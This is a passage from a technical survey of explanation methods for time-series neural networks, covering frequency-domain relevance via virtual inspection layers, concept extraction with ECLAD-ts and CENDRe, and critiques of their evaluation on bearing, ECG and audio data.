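The two arguments are independent. If a unit in a bearing network responded only to 108 impacts a second, it would be as clean as a unit can be, but most engineers would see only noise if its reference examples were raw vibration traces. Conversely, anyone can recognize the vehicles and alligators in the photographs for the mixed channel in VGG-16, but the channel still responds to both.

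Vielhaben and colleagues show relevance as frequencies, which makes the display clearer but doesn't separate the patterns in a mixed unit. Learned dictionaries of hidden features are meant to address that mixing, though a cleaner unit is no easier to read on a raw trace.

But a mixed unit is much harder to spot when the signal is hard to read. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responds to both vehicles and scales by looking at photographs, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also recommend visual inspection for checking a CAV. If half the traces for a vibration unit showed impacts and the other half showed electrical interference, an engineer might look at all of them without noticing the difference.

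### When the whole is easier to read than its parts

The best reply to Vielhaben and colleagues is that people can understand a concept even if they cannot interpret the features beneath it. They recognise stripes at once, although no single pixel shows a stripe. Similarly, cardiologists read a QRS complex as a whole rather than voltage by voltage. If unreadable features always made a concept unreadable, concept explanations of photographs would fail too.

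This reply works only if somebody can understand the concept as a whole. People see stripes without training, and cardiologists learn to see QRS complexes. A definition can also make a concept understandable, as with the impact rates of damaged bearings, and so can a familiar word such as "infection".

The reply is weakest when a method finds a pattern that nobody has named and displays it on a signal that few people can read, as could happen if someone used CRP on gearbox vibrations. A readable explanation would be especially valuable there, because the pattern might be a sign of damage that engineers don't know about. The reply also doesn't help when a CAV tracks something other than the concept it is named after, because a clear name then makes the explanation more misleading.

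To test whether people understand a hidden unit, researchers could show engineers ten reference examples for it, then new recordings, half of which activate the unit strongly, and ask whether each new recording does. Engineers who did much better than 50 percent would have learned to recognise the pattern, even if they had no name for it. A poor result could mean either that the signal was hard to read or that the unit responds to several patterns and the ten examples showed only one. To find out which, the researchers could repeat the test with the same unit and recordings, plotted as frequencies. If the engineers then did well, the original plots had made the signal hard to read.

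## Showing relevance as frequencies: virtual inspection layers

An engineer can plot a vibration recording as frequencies, but if the network takes time points as input, its attribution map still highlights time points. Retraining it on frequencies would produce a different network, which might rely on different patterns. Virtual inspection layers instead convert the existing network's relevance scores from time points to frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues introduced them in 2023, in the same paper that criticised concept explanations, and the final version appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in 2024.

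### Two layers that cancel out

The method puts two extra layers in front of a trained network. The first transforms the signal into a form that people can read, such as a list of frequencies, and the second transforms it back. If f is the network and T is the transform, then

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))).

The network receives the same measurements as before, so its output doesn't change. But between the two new layers the signal is expressed as frequencies, and an attribution method can assign relevance to them as if they were the input.

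This takes especially little extra computation with LRP, because it has already calculated the relevance of every time point and only has to propagate it back through one more layer, T⁻¹. Gradient-based methods also work, but they have to run on the extended network.

The Fourier transform describes N measurements as a sum of N waves. The wave with k cycles per window has a strength rₖ and a phase φₖ, and its value at time point n is

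zₖₙ = (1/√N) · rₖ · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ).

Adding up these values for all k from 0 to N − 1 gives the measurement xₙ. T⁻¹ is therefore a layer that only adds up contributions, and LRP's usual rule applies. Each wave receives a share of a time point's relevance equal to its share of the measurement:

Rₖ = Σₙ (zₖₙ / xₙ) · Rₙ.

For each time point, the shares add up to 1, so the frequencies have the same total relevance as the time points.

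The formula in the 2023 preprint leaves out the factor 1/√N, which would make the total √N times too large. It also has a minus sign in front of φₖ, which can turn positive relevance into negative.

If a measurement is zero, the calculation would require dividing by zero. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that such a point has no relevance to pass on. This is true for LRP rules that distribute relevance according to contributions, but not for the rule that distributes it equally.

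### A wave, a peak and a flat line

Suppose a detector multiplies each of the measurements 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 by a weight of the same value and adds up the products. Its output is 4, and each of the four non-zero measurements has a relevance of 1.

With the factor 1/√N, the signal's strength at k = 2 is 4/√8, or about 1.41. At the first time point, the two-cycle wave contributes 1.41/√8 = 0.5, half of the measurement. The other half comes from k = 6, because a six-cycle wave has the same values as a two-cycle wave at these eight points. Each relevance of 1 is therefore split equally between k = 2 and k = 6, which end up with 2 each.

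The Fourier transform splits every oscillation like this between k and its mirror, N − k, so graphs usually show only the lower half of the frequencies. Only k = 0, which represents the signal's average level, and k = N/2 have no separate mirror.

The table adds three more signals, each with a detector whose weights match it.

| Signal | Relevance of time points 0 to 7 | Relevance of frequencies 0 to 7 |
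|---|---|---|
| Two-cycle wave | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Same wave, delayed by one | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Single peak of height 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 each |
| Flat line of height 1 | 1 each | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Delaying the wave moves all of its relevance to different time points but leaves it at the same frequencies. The single peak is better explained by time points, because a sharp spike contains every frequency equally. Converting relevance to frequencies therefore makes rhythms easier to read, but it makes brief events harder to read.

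### When and how fast

A list of frequencies for a whole recording doesn't show when each oscillation occurred. The short-time version of the method cuts the signal into windows and transforms each one separately, which gives a relevance for each frequency in each window. If the windows overlap, a measurement belongs to several of them, so the inverse transform adds up the windows and divides by their total weight at that point. The total relevance stays the same.

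Shorter windows locate an oscillation more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency. A 0.1-second window can only measure frequencies in steps of 10 cycles a second, while a 0.5-second window can measure them in steps of 2. Windows with sharp edges separate neighbouring frequencies better, but they spread some of a strong oscillation's energy over distant frequencies, where it can hide weaker oscillations. Smooth edges reduce this spread but make neighbouring frequencies harder to separate.

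*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extended virtual inspection layers to wavelet transforms, which stretch a short wave pattern and shift it along the signal. The pattern is shorter for high frequencies and longer for low ones, so the user doesn't have to choose one window length for all frequencies. In one stretch of sleep EEG, the continuous wavelet transform clearly showed a peak that was hard to see with fixed windows.

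### Tones with a known answer

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested their method on artificial signals of 2,560 measurements, each a mixture of waves with fewer than 60 cycles. They trained two networks, one with almost no noise and one with strong noise, to report which of four tones (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles) were present, which gave 16 possible answers. Both networks were more than 99 percent accurate, so the researchers assumed that only the four tones should have positive relevance. They measured the share of all positive relevance that fell on the tones present in the signal.

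| Display | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With strong noise, most of the missing relevance was on frequencies above 60 cycles, where there was only noise. Short windows score low because their frequency steps are coarse. In a window that covers a tenth of the signal, the steps are 10 cycles apart, so each of the four tones falls between two steps and spreads over several of them. Short windows give better timing, but this doesn't help here because the tones last for the whole signal.

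Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input scored the same as LRP because the network was nearly linear. Sensitivity, which uses the gradient alone, scored only 0.51 with little noise and 0.46 with strong noise. It ignores how strong each frequency is, so it can highlight a tone that the network would respond to but that isn't in the signal.

Two later comparisons were less favourable to LRP. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) trained new networks on the same task and measured the share of true tones among the frequencies with the highest relevance. LRP with a virtual inspection layer found 99.1 percent of them for the network trained with little noise, but only 63.8 percent for the one trained with strong noise. Their own method, FreqRISE, found them all in both cases. It switches off random sets of frequencies and records how the output changes. This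 took 3,000 runs of the network for each signal, whereas LRP needs one backward pass.

Both networks were perfectly accurate and the test signals contained no noise, so network mistakes or noise in those signals are unlikely to explain why LRP missed some tones. Even if a network is accurate and its frequency map looks tidy, an analyst can't assume that the map includes every tone the network used.

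Frehr and colleagues tested explanation methods on the pairs of tones that telephone keypads produce. Each pair occurred in only one of ten time windows, along with up to four irrelevant tones. Their own method, XACT, learns a mask that removes as much of the signal as possible while keeping the prediction the same. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if the two correct tones always rank above everything else. LRP scored 0.864, FreqRISE 0.969 and XACT 0.970.

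No method was best on every measure for either set of real recordings, spoken digits or sleep EEG. LRP's explanations changed least when the input was altered slightly. FreqRISE did almost too well in a test that adds frequencies back in order of importance. On the sleep recordings, the average probability of the correct class rose to 0.95, although the network was right only 80 percent of the time. FreqRISE had apparently found frequencies that push the network towards the correct answer, even where it had originally been wrong.

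### Background noise as a shortcut

Vielhaben and colleagues next used AudioMNIST, a collection of digits spoken by 60 people. They trained one network on the original recordings and another on a version in which they had added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every zero. Both networks were about 94 percent accurate. But when the researchers added the noise to other digits, the second network classified 98 percent of them as zeros, so it had learned to use the noise as a shortcut.

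In the time domain, both networks' relevance covered most of the spoken word, and the only visible difference was that the second network's relevance also covered the silence before and after it. In the frequency domain, the first network's relevance was on the pitch of the voice and its multiples, while the second's was between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was. The relevance of the silence might have made a careful analyst suspicious, but the frequencies also point to the noise as the cause.

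The method also allows comparisons between networks with different inputs. The researchers trained one network on sound waves and another on frequencies to recognise whether a speaker was male or female, and displayed the relevance of both as frequencies. The average correlation between the two sets of relevance scores was only 0.43. For male voices, the first network relied on the basic pitch, between about 99 and 156 cycles a second, and on two of its multiples, while the second relied mostly on the basic pitch. For female voices, the second network also used noise at 18 to 20 cycles a second. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this use of noise, because the second network was more accurate than the first, at 98 percent against 92.

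Frequencies may make an explanation clearer, but the results on the digit task give no reason to think that they make LRP more accurate. The researchers started with an empty signal and restored its parts in order of relevance. The probability of the correct digit, averaged over the whole process, was higher when they restored time points (0.73) than when they restored frequencies (0.66). When they instead removed the most relevant parts first, the average was 0.28 for both. They caution that such tests may not be comparable between domains, because removing time points distorts a signal differently from removing frequencies.

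### The average level of a heartbeat

The ECG experiment used the same MIT-BIH recordings as the CRP heartbeat study. For a normal beat, the relevance of the time points suggested that the network relied mainly on the QRS complex. The short-time version also showed relevance at the QRS complex, at around ten cycles per window. But when Vielhaben and colleagues looked at the frequencies of the whole beat, a large part of the relevance was at k = 0, the average level of the signal.

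The frequency k = 0 had the highest relevance in 44.3 percent of all test beats, and in an even larger share of the normal beats. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a shortcut for these beats instead of the features cardiologists use.

The CRP study seemed more reassuring because it found channels for a high peak and a valley, which are plausible signs of a ventricular beat. The two studies used similar but evidently different networks.

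| | Achtibat and colleagues | Vielhaben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 150 measurements, or 1.2 seconds | 1.5 seconds at 125 measurements a second |
| Network | Three convolutional and three dense layers | Three convolutional and three dense layers |
| Accuracy | 89% on average | 95.3% |
| Main finding | Channels for a peak and a low, rising signal | Highest relevance often at the average level |

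Both findings could be true of the same network. The CRP study found first-layer channels that respond to high or low signal values, and a frequency display would show at least part of their relevance at k = 0. A channel can therefore look medically sensible in a snippet and still depend partly on the average level of the whole trace.

The figure of 44.3 percent is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it may appear, because it is the share of beats in which k = 0 ranked first, not the share of relevance at k = 0. The relevance of a sharp spike is spread over many frequencies, while that of the average level is all at k = 0. If k = 0 had 20 percent of the relevance and the QRS complex had the other 80 percent, spread evenly over 16 frequencies, each of those frequencies would have 5 percent and k = 0 would still rank first. The single normal beat is better evidence in this respect, because k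 = 0 had a large part of its total relevance.

The average level may also contain medical information. A wide wave raises it, and so does a slow heart rate. Kachuee and colleagues made each piece 1.2 times as long as the gap between beats, so a slower heart rate gives a longer piece that needs fewer zeros as padding. At 60 beats a minute, the piece lasts 1.2 seconds and zeros fill 20 percent of a 1.5-second window. At 100 beats a minute, it lasts 0.72 seconds and zeros fill 52 percent. If the piece itself averages 0.25 in both cases, the whole input averages 0.20 at the slower rate and 0.12 at the faster one. A network that uses this average may be detecting the heart rate indirectly. The average would still be a poor basis for a diagnosis, because it changes with the length of the window.

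Relevance at k = 0 also depends on which signal value is set to zero. Achtibat and colleagues subtracted 0.2115 from every measurement before training, so a typical beat averages near zero and has little at k = 0 to receive relevance. A network trained without this step could give the same answers by including the subtraction in its first layer, but LRP might then assign much more relevance to the average. This is another reason why the result from one ECG network may not hold for the other.

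A direct test would shift all beats to the same average level and measure how many the network still classified correctly. Vielhaben and colleagues confirmed the audio shortcut similarly, by adding noise to other digits, but they report no such test for the ECG network. Their analysis gives good reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

The normal beat also shows why one display may not be enough. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* offers a way to detect when time and frequency explanations disagree. It uses the uncertainty principle, which implies that a signal can't be concentrated in both time and frequency. If one explanation highlights only a few time points and another only a few frequencies, they can't be describing the same part of the signal. The paper found such cases with several kinds of network and attribution method.

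### Choosing what to look at

The user has to know beforehand which form of the signal will be readable. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extended integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform and found that different transforms did best on different datasets. They warn that a badly chosen transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

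They also give a good example of a task where frequencies are a suitable choice. A network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor should use the frequency of the pulse and ignore movement. In a recording where its error was under one beat a minute, the important frequencies were the pulse frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where its error was almost 27 beats a minute, the important frequencies were unrelated to the heart. Removing the most important 3 percent of the frequencies changed the estimates by 66 beats a minute on average, compared with 10 for removing the most important 3 percent of the time points.

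Vielhaben and colleagues tested only single-channel signals. They suggest transforming each channel separately when there are several, but acknowledge that this can't reveal interactions between channels, such as the leads of an ECG. Kechris and colleagues partly address this with independent component analysis, which combines the channels into components that vary as independently of one another as possible. In an EEG recording of a seizure, it separated most of the epileptic activity from muscle movements, and the seizure detector relied mainly on the epileptic part. The predicted probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average when the researchers kept only the most important component, compared with 0.44 when they kept only a random one. This shows which sources of activity matter, but not whether the network combines them.

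Frequency relevance also explains one prediction at a time and does not identify concepts. A map with relevance at 108 and 216 cycles a second doesn't show whether one hidden unit detects both frequencies or two units each detect one.

CRP could be combined with the Fourier formula to show which frequencies matter to channel 41. CRP already calculates how much relevance reaches each time point through a chosen channel, and the formula does not require relevance to come from the whole network. This might help settle whether the channel depends on a low level or on a fall and rebound, since only a low level would have most of its relevance at k = 0. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) used virtual inspection layers to show concepts found across a whole dataset as frequency bands.

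Vielhaben and colleagues also proposed inserting a transform and its inverse between two hidden layers, but did not test this. A Fourier transform would show how quickly a channel's activations rise and fall. These frequencies are not the same as those in the heartbeat and may be no easier to interpret. They suggest principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, or an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Either could replace single units with combinations, but a person would still have to work out what each combination responds to.

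## Finding concepts by clustering activations: ECLAD-ts and CENDRe

Concept extraction automatically groups similar activations and treats each group as a concept. It then shows where each concept occurs in the data and scores its importance to the network. By contrast, TCAV can test only the concepts an analyst thinks of, and CRP leaves the analyst with dozens of channels to interpret one at a time.

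In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) find concepts in photographs by cutting the images into patches and grouping the patches with similar activations. They then score each group with TCAV. They argue that people who choose the concepts themselves may not choose the right ones. Extracting concepts means nobody has to guess them beforehand, but someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

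### When a snippet is the whole series

*Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi, 2022) introduced MultiVISION, an extraction method for time series. It resembles an earlier method for single-channel series from *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2020). The earlier method takes the highest 5 percent of a hidden channel's activations, cuts out the receptive field of each, sorts these snippets into 64 groups and plots the average of each group.

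To check that these snippets matter to the channel, they kept the snippets unchanged and replaced other points in the input with random values. The channel's activations changed about 5 percent less than when they kept the same number of points chosen by LRP. With zeros instead of random values, this advantage mostly disappeared as they replaced more points.

Series with several input channels need an extra step, because a pattern may involve more than one channel. *MTS2Graph* (Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi, 2023) runs the network on every combination of channels, with the others set to zero. The number of combinations rises from three for two ECG leads to 4,095 for twelve.

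Receptive fields cause a more serious problem. Snippets from the small heartbeat network are all shorter than a beat, but Holzapfel and colleagues give the receptive field of a ten-block InceptionTime network as 343 time steps. Nine successive filters of length 39 would produce this figure (1 + 9 × 38 = 343). If the series has only 150 time steps, every unit's snippet is the entire series. MultiVISION then groups whole inputs, and its display can't show which part of them a unit responded to.

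This is more a problem with the display than with the network, because a unit can respond mainly to a small part of its receptive field. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that MultiVISION might work if it showed only that part.

### A descriptor for every time step

Holzapfel and colleagues adapted the image method ECLAD into ECLAD-ts, which doesn't use snippets. They choose several layers of a trained convolutional network and stretch each layer's activations to the length of the input. At every time step, they join the activations from all these layers into one list of numbers, called the descriptor. The descriptor combines early layers, which respond to details, with later ones, which respond to longer patterns.

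The k-means algorithm then groups the descriptors from many series. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each descriptor to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Each final centre defines a concept. For example, suppose each descriptor has three numbers and the centres are (0, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0.5, 2). A time step with the descriptor (0.9, 0.3, 1.8) is about 1.9 from the first centre and 0.3 from the second, so it belongs to the second concept. A concept's mask marks all the time steps in that concept, which an analyst sees as highlighted stretches of the signal.

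ECLAD-ts scores a concept's importance using the gradient of the gap between the class scores, which is how much the gap would widen if a single measurement rose slightly. It sums the gradients within the concept's mask, separately for each input channel, and averages the sums over the series that contain the concept. It then divides by the largest absolute result to give a score between −1 and 1. Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the concept helps the network tell the classes apart, and a negative score as a sign that it makes the network less certain.

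The sum can hide an important pattern. Suppose a network detects a narrow peak with the weights −1, 2, −1, as in the earlier example. The gradients equal these weights and add up to 0, so the peak would look unimportant even if the network used nothing else. An earlier pilot, *Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD* (Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe, 2024), added up absolute values instead, which would give the peak a score of 4 before scaling but can't produce negative scores. Both versions also tend to favour concepts with long masks, because there are more gradients to add up.

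### Perfect accuracy without the planted shape

Holzapfel and colleagues planted patterns in artificial series, as Mincu and colleagues had, and checked whether ECLAD-ts found them. They used two measures that Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) introduced in *ECLAD* for images.

Representation correctness measures how closely the concept masks match the planted patterns. The total distance between a mask and a pattern is the sum of the distances from each time step in the pattern to the nearest step in the mask, and from each step in the mask to the nearest step in the pattern. If the pattern covers steps 3 to 5 and the mask covers steps 4 to 7, the distances are 1, 0 and 0 from pattern to mask, and 0, 0, 1 and 2 from mask to pattern, for a total of 4. A concept counts as aligned if its total distance to an important planted pattern is small enough. Representation correctness is the negative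 of the average total distance across aligned concepts, so a perfect score is 0.

Importance correctness checks whether aligned concepts get higher importance scores than the others:

importance correctness = (average importance of aligned concepts − average importance of other concepts) / highest importance.

If two aligned concepts have importance scores of 1.0 and 0.6 and two others have 0.4 and 0.2, the result is the difference between the two means, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

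Holzapfel and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network with ten random seeds each, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. In the first dataset, one class had a planted shape on a noisy background and the other had only the background. All the networks classified the validation series perfectly. But in the example they show, the most important concept was the background, and the concepts for the planted shape had lower scores. They conclude that the network mostly detects whether anything interrupts the background, which is a shortcut.

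In the second dataset, one class had an upward bump and the other a downward bump. The example network seemed to rely mainly on whether a series had the downward bump, which is enough for perfect accuracy because any series without one belongs to the other class.

Either shortcut could fail on new data. A network that detects only interruptions in the background might misclassify one caused by a loose cable as the planted shape. But the evidence for this shortcut depends on the importance score, and the background has a much longer mask than the shape. A more direct test would interrupt the background with a different shape. If the network still detected the planted shape, that would show it uses the shortcut.

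The shortcuts also complicate the measures of correctness. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the measures assume the network has learned the intended patterns. If it hasn't, an extraction method could score lower for describing the network accurately. Holzapfel and colleagues partly solve this by also counting the uninterrupted background in the first dataset as a planted pattern.

ECLAD-ts did better than MultiVISION and two image methods in most comparisons. On the second dataset, MultiVISION never produced an aligned concept. MultiVISION may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers changed its clustering method and had to add an importance score.

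On a third dataset, which had two input channels with a different shape planted in each, only ECLAD-ts produced aligned concepts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ECLAD-ts finds when a concept occurs but not in which channel. It makes one copy of the mask for each channel, so one copy is bound to be in the right channel, and only the importance scores can show which one.

### Drawing a gun or pointing a finger

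GunPoint is a small dataset of real movements that researchers often use for testing. Each series has 150 time steps and tracks an actor's hand. In one class the actor draws a replica gun from a holster, aims and puts it back, and in the other the actor makes the same movement with an empty hand. Earlier research had found that actors with the gun make a small extra lift of the hand before raising it to aim, and that actors without it let their hand overshoot as it comes down.

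ECLAD-ts found concepts at both places in an InceptionTime network whose accuracy was 96.6 percent. MultiVISION's masks covered most of the series, as expected with a receptive field of 343 steps. The pilot study on the same dataset also used concepts to examine a series that the network wrongly assigned to the positive class. Two concepts typical of the correct class were missing, and one that strongly supports the positive class was present.

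These concepts are easy to understand because the signal is the position of a hand and the differences already had names. Holzapfel and colleagues also tested ECLAD-ts on force measurements from a metal press, where experts had already said which slopes matter. In both cases, the researchers could recognise a good concept because they knew what to look for. An analyst using extraction to discover an unknown pattern would not have this help.

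The number of concepts also affected the results. Holzapfel and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and chose the examples in the paper by eye. Too few concepts group different patterns together, and too many split one pattern into several. As with CAVs, an analyst could keep adjusting the settings until the concepts match expectations.

### Letting the groups determine their number

Holzapfel and colleagues introduced CENDRe in 2026, partly to avoid this choice. It starts with the same kind of descriptors but groups them in two stages. First, k-means forms 50 small groups. CENDRe then merges similar groups step by step and, among the results with two to ten concepts, keeps the one with the highest silhouette score.

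The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each item, a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The item's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75. CENDRe averages this score over the 50 small groups. Using the average removes the temptation to choose a number that gives familiar concepts, but well-separated groups may not be patterns a person would recognise.

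CENDRe also displays concepts differently. Instead of marking every time step in a group, it asks which parts of the input make the network's activations fit the group. Its presence score compares a descriptor z with the nearest small centre of its own concept, μ, and with the small centres of all other concepts:

presence = 1 / (1 + distance from z to μ) − average of 1 / (1 + distance from z to each other centre).

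If μ is 0.25 away and two other centres are 1 and 4 away, the presence score is 0.8 − (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. CENDRe then takes the gradient of this score, which measures how much the score would rise if a measurement rose slightly, and keeps only the positive values as the mask.

A virtual inspection layer lets the same gradient pass through to the frequencies. The mask then shows how much the concept's presence would rise if one frequency became stronger without shifting in time. This explains why the network assigns a stretch of signal to the concept, whereas the frequency maps of Vielhaben and colleagues explain why the network gives a particular answer.

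Keeping only positive gradient values can make a time mask misleading. Suppose a network detects a valley with the weights 1, −2, 1. Raising the lowest measurement would weaken the valley, so the gradient there is negative and CENDRe discards it. The mask therefore marks the two sides of the valley but not the bottom. A frequency mask doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the strength of an oscillation rather than on whether a single value rises.

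CENDRe measures importance by checking whether the class score is sensitive to the same parts of the input as the presence score. ECLAD-ts also relies on shared location. Suppose one hidden feature follows the height of the QRS complex and another follows its width. Both respond to the same part of the input, so even if the network used only the width, these methods might rate the height as important too. TCAV has a better chance of separating the two because it tests a direction in the hidden layer.

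### Planted shapes and planted frequencies

Holzapfel and colleagues tested CENDRe on 15 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 series of 400 time steps. In nine of them, the classes differed in short shapes such as squares and triangles, and in the other six they differed in frequency bands, such as 70 to 75 Hz. The researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network (InceptionTime, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) on every dataset, with 11 seeds each.

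They also changed the measures. Representation correctness is now the share of a mask that falls inside a planted pattern, averaged over the best-matching concept for each pattern. Importance correctness now uses each concept's best match with any pattern and gives more weight to the more important concepts. Both run from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages, including those for two variants of CENDRe that group the descriptors differently.

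| Method | Shapes: representation | Shapes: importance | Frequencies: representation | Frequencies: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENDRe, standard | 0.651 | 0.792 | 0.510 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, density-based grouping | 0.633 | 0.858 | 0.511 | 0.791 |
| CENDRe, k-means only | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.571 | 0.701 |
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 | – | – |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 | – | – |

The paper describes CENDRe's representation correctness as comparable to that of ECLAD-ts, but ECLAD-ts had the highest average on all nine shape datasets. Part of its lead comes from how the researchers compared the methods. They ran ECLAD-ts, MultiVISION and the k-means variant with five different numbers of concepts and reported the run with the best representation score for each method, while standard CENDRe had only one attempt.

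The masks also differ for a planted square, with ECLAD-ts marking the whole square and CENDRe marking the corners most strongly. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the network uses only part of the square and that CENDRe shows this more faithfully. They may be right, but the planted pattern can't confirm it, because we know only where the square is, not which part of it the network uses.

A more basic weakness of both measures is that a mask can get credit without singling out any frequencies. A network can learn that a pattern is absent, so the researchers count each absence as a pattern too. The absence of the 70 to 75 Hz band covers all the other frequencies. The band contains only 6 of the 201 frequencies, so a mask spread evenly over all of them would have about 97 percent of its weight outside the band. It would get nearly 0 for the band and nearly 1 for its absence, which gives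 a representation correctness of about 0.5. Its importance correctness would be above 0.95, because that measure counts only the best match.

CENDRe's averages on the frequency datasets were 0.51 and 0.79, so a completely uninformative mask would do about as well on the first measure and better on the second. This may also be why MultiVISION beat ECLAD-ts on importance, even though its masks matched nothing recognisable in the examples. CENDRe's scores are poor evidence that its masks usually fall in the planted bands, though they don't show that it failed.

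The individual examples are more convincing. In a ResNet-18 trained to tell 125–130 Hz from 170–175 Hz, the time masks have no readable pattern, while the frequency masks have clear peaks. One concept falls in the higher planted band. The frequency masks are therefore more useful than the time masks to a person trying to understand this network.

### A readable display of a mixed concept

The other concept in the same network combines the band at 125 to 130 Hz with very low frequencies, where the background waves are. Holzapfel and colleagues take this as a sign that the network combines several frequencies. The network could instead have separate hidden features for the band and the background, which the clustering put together because they occur at the same time steps.

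Filtering out each component separately could help distinguish these explanations. If removing either one took the time steps out of the group, the concept would depend on the combination. If the time steps stayed in the group without the low frequencies, the planted band would be enough on its own.

This example supports treating the two readings of Vielhaben and colleagues' objection separately. The display is clear, with a wide gap between two groups of frequencies, but the concept it shows isn't a single pattern. A person who named it after its higher band would describe only part of it.

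The choice of display also affects how clear a concept looks. For an InceptionTime network trained on the bands at 70–75 and 170–175 Hz, a display of frequencies over the whole series showed one concept in the higher band for only one of the two example series from that band's class. A display with short time windows showed it in both, at a few isolated moments. A wavelet display could not isolate the band because its highest range ran from 100 to 200 Hz.

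Concepts also vary between networks. The researchers reran CENDRe on four datasets with the number of small groups ranging from 11 to 3,200. On average, the number of groups explained 2% of the variance in representation correctness, while the random seed explained 70%. The analyst therefore doesn't need to choose the number of groups very carefully, but an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another with the same design and training data.

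The figure of 0.70 is a share of a modest variance. Within each dataset, the standard deviation of standard CENDRe's score was between 0.03 and 0.08. The experiment also used the same seed to train the network and to run CENDRe, so it can't show how much each contributed to the variation. Running CENDRe repeatedly on one trained network would separate the two, because differences between networks could not explain any change in the concepts.

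### What 2,000 Hz says about a bearing

Holzapfel and colleagues also applied CENDRe to the Case Western bearing recordings, which Decker and colleagues had used to test TCAV. The recordings come from two sensors and fall into four classes: healthy bearings and faults at three locations. In an InceptionTime network, each concept occurred almost entirely in one class. The clearest concept had a sharp peak at about 2,000 Hz on the sensor at the drive end of the motor. Others had weaker peaks between 800 and 1,000 Hz.

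According to the paper, such masks expose the characteristic fault frequencies that experts use. Engineers normally use this term for the rate of impacts, such as the 108 per second calculated earlier. A peak at 2,000 Hz more likely comes from the ringing that each impact sets off. Engineers also examine this ringing, but its pitch depends on the machine, while the impact rate identifies the damaged part. The concept therefore suggests that the network uses the ringing, but doesn't show whether it also uses the impact rate, which Decker and colleagues tested directly.

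On the Paderborn recordings, CENDRe found the same frequency bands in an InceptionTime and a DenseNet: a pair at 0.6 and 1.3 kHz and others at about 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz. According to the paper, the structure of such machines resonates in these bands. Finding them in two kinds of network suggests that they are useful for the task and not a quirk of one network.

The concepts varied more between the two networks than the bands did. In the InceptionTime, one concept combined the bands at 2 and 3.4 kHz with the lower pair. In the DenseNet, one concept had its strongest peak at 3.4 kHz, and another was mostly a peak at 1.3 kHz. An engineer could probably put more trust in a report that both networks use these bands than in a claim that a particular combination of them is one concept.

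Heartbeats are harder for CENDRe to explain. In ECG200, a dataset that contrasts normal beats with heart attacks, CENDRe divided each beat into four consecutive segments. The two most important were a deep downward wave and the plateau after it. This division is sensible because cardiologists also read a beat wave by wave. But like attribution maps, the masks only show where the network detected something, without identifying it.

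Frequencies are not much help here, because all four concepts had their strongest peaks at similar low frequencies. They can even be misleading, as in a semiconductor production dataset where the frequency mask for one concept covered the whole range almost evenly. The signal was a sudden step, which, like a single peak, is easier to recognise in the time domain.

### One group per time step

ECLAD-ts and CENDRe work only on convolutional networks. Both assume that a hidden unit's activation at a given time step represents the signal around that step, and that a pattern produces similar activations wherever it occurs. Either assumption may fail in a transformer.

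Neither method has been tested with users. Holzapfel and colleagues propose studies in which experts use CENDRe's masks in their own field, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues had already said that tests with planted patterns can't replace studies with people. Such studies could also check whether experts agree on what a concept means. If engineers gave the same mask different names, the method would have found a group of activations but not a concept in the ordinary sense.

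Clustering also assigns each time step to exactly one concept. This works well when patterns follow one another, as the waves of a heartbeat do, but less well when they overlap. If electrical interference coincides with a QRS complex, the method has to group those time steps with the QRS complexes, with the interference, or in a separate cluster for the combination. Ten patterns that can occur together freely would give 1,023 possible combinations, far more than the ten concepts that CENDRe allows.

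## Sparse autoencoders on time-series models

Unlike clustering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe overlapping patterns, such as a heartbeat and electrical interference, as a sum of separate parts. It learns a dictionary of patterns, usually with many more entries than the layer has units, and uses only a small part of it at a time. Researchers hope each entry will respond to one pattern, even where single units are polysemantic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes an SAE for a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

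### Splitting a mixed unit

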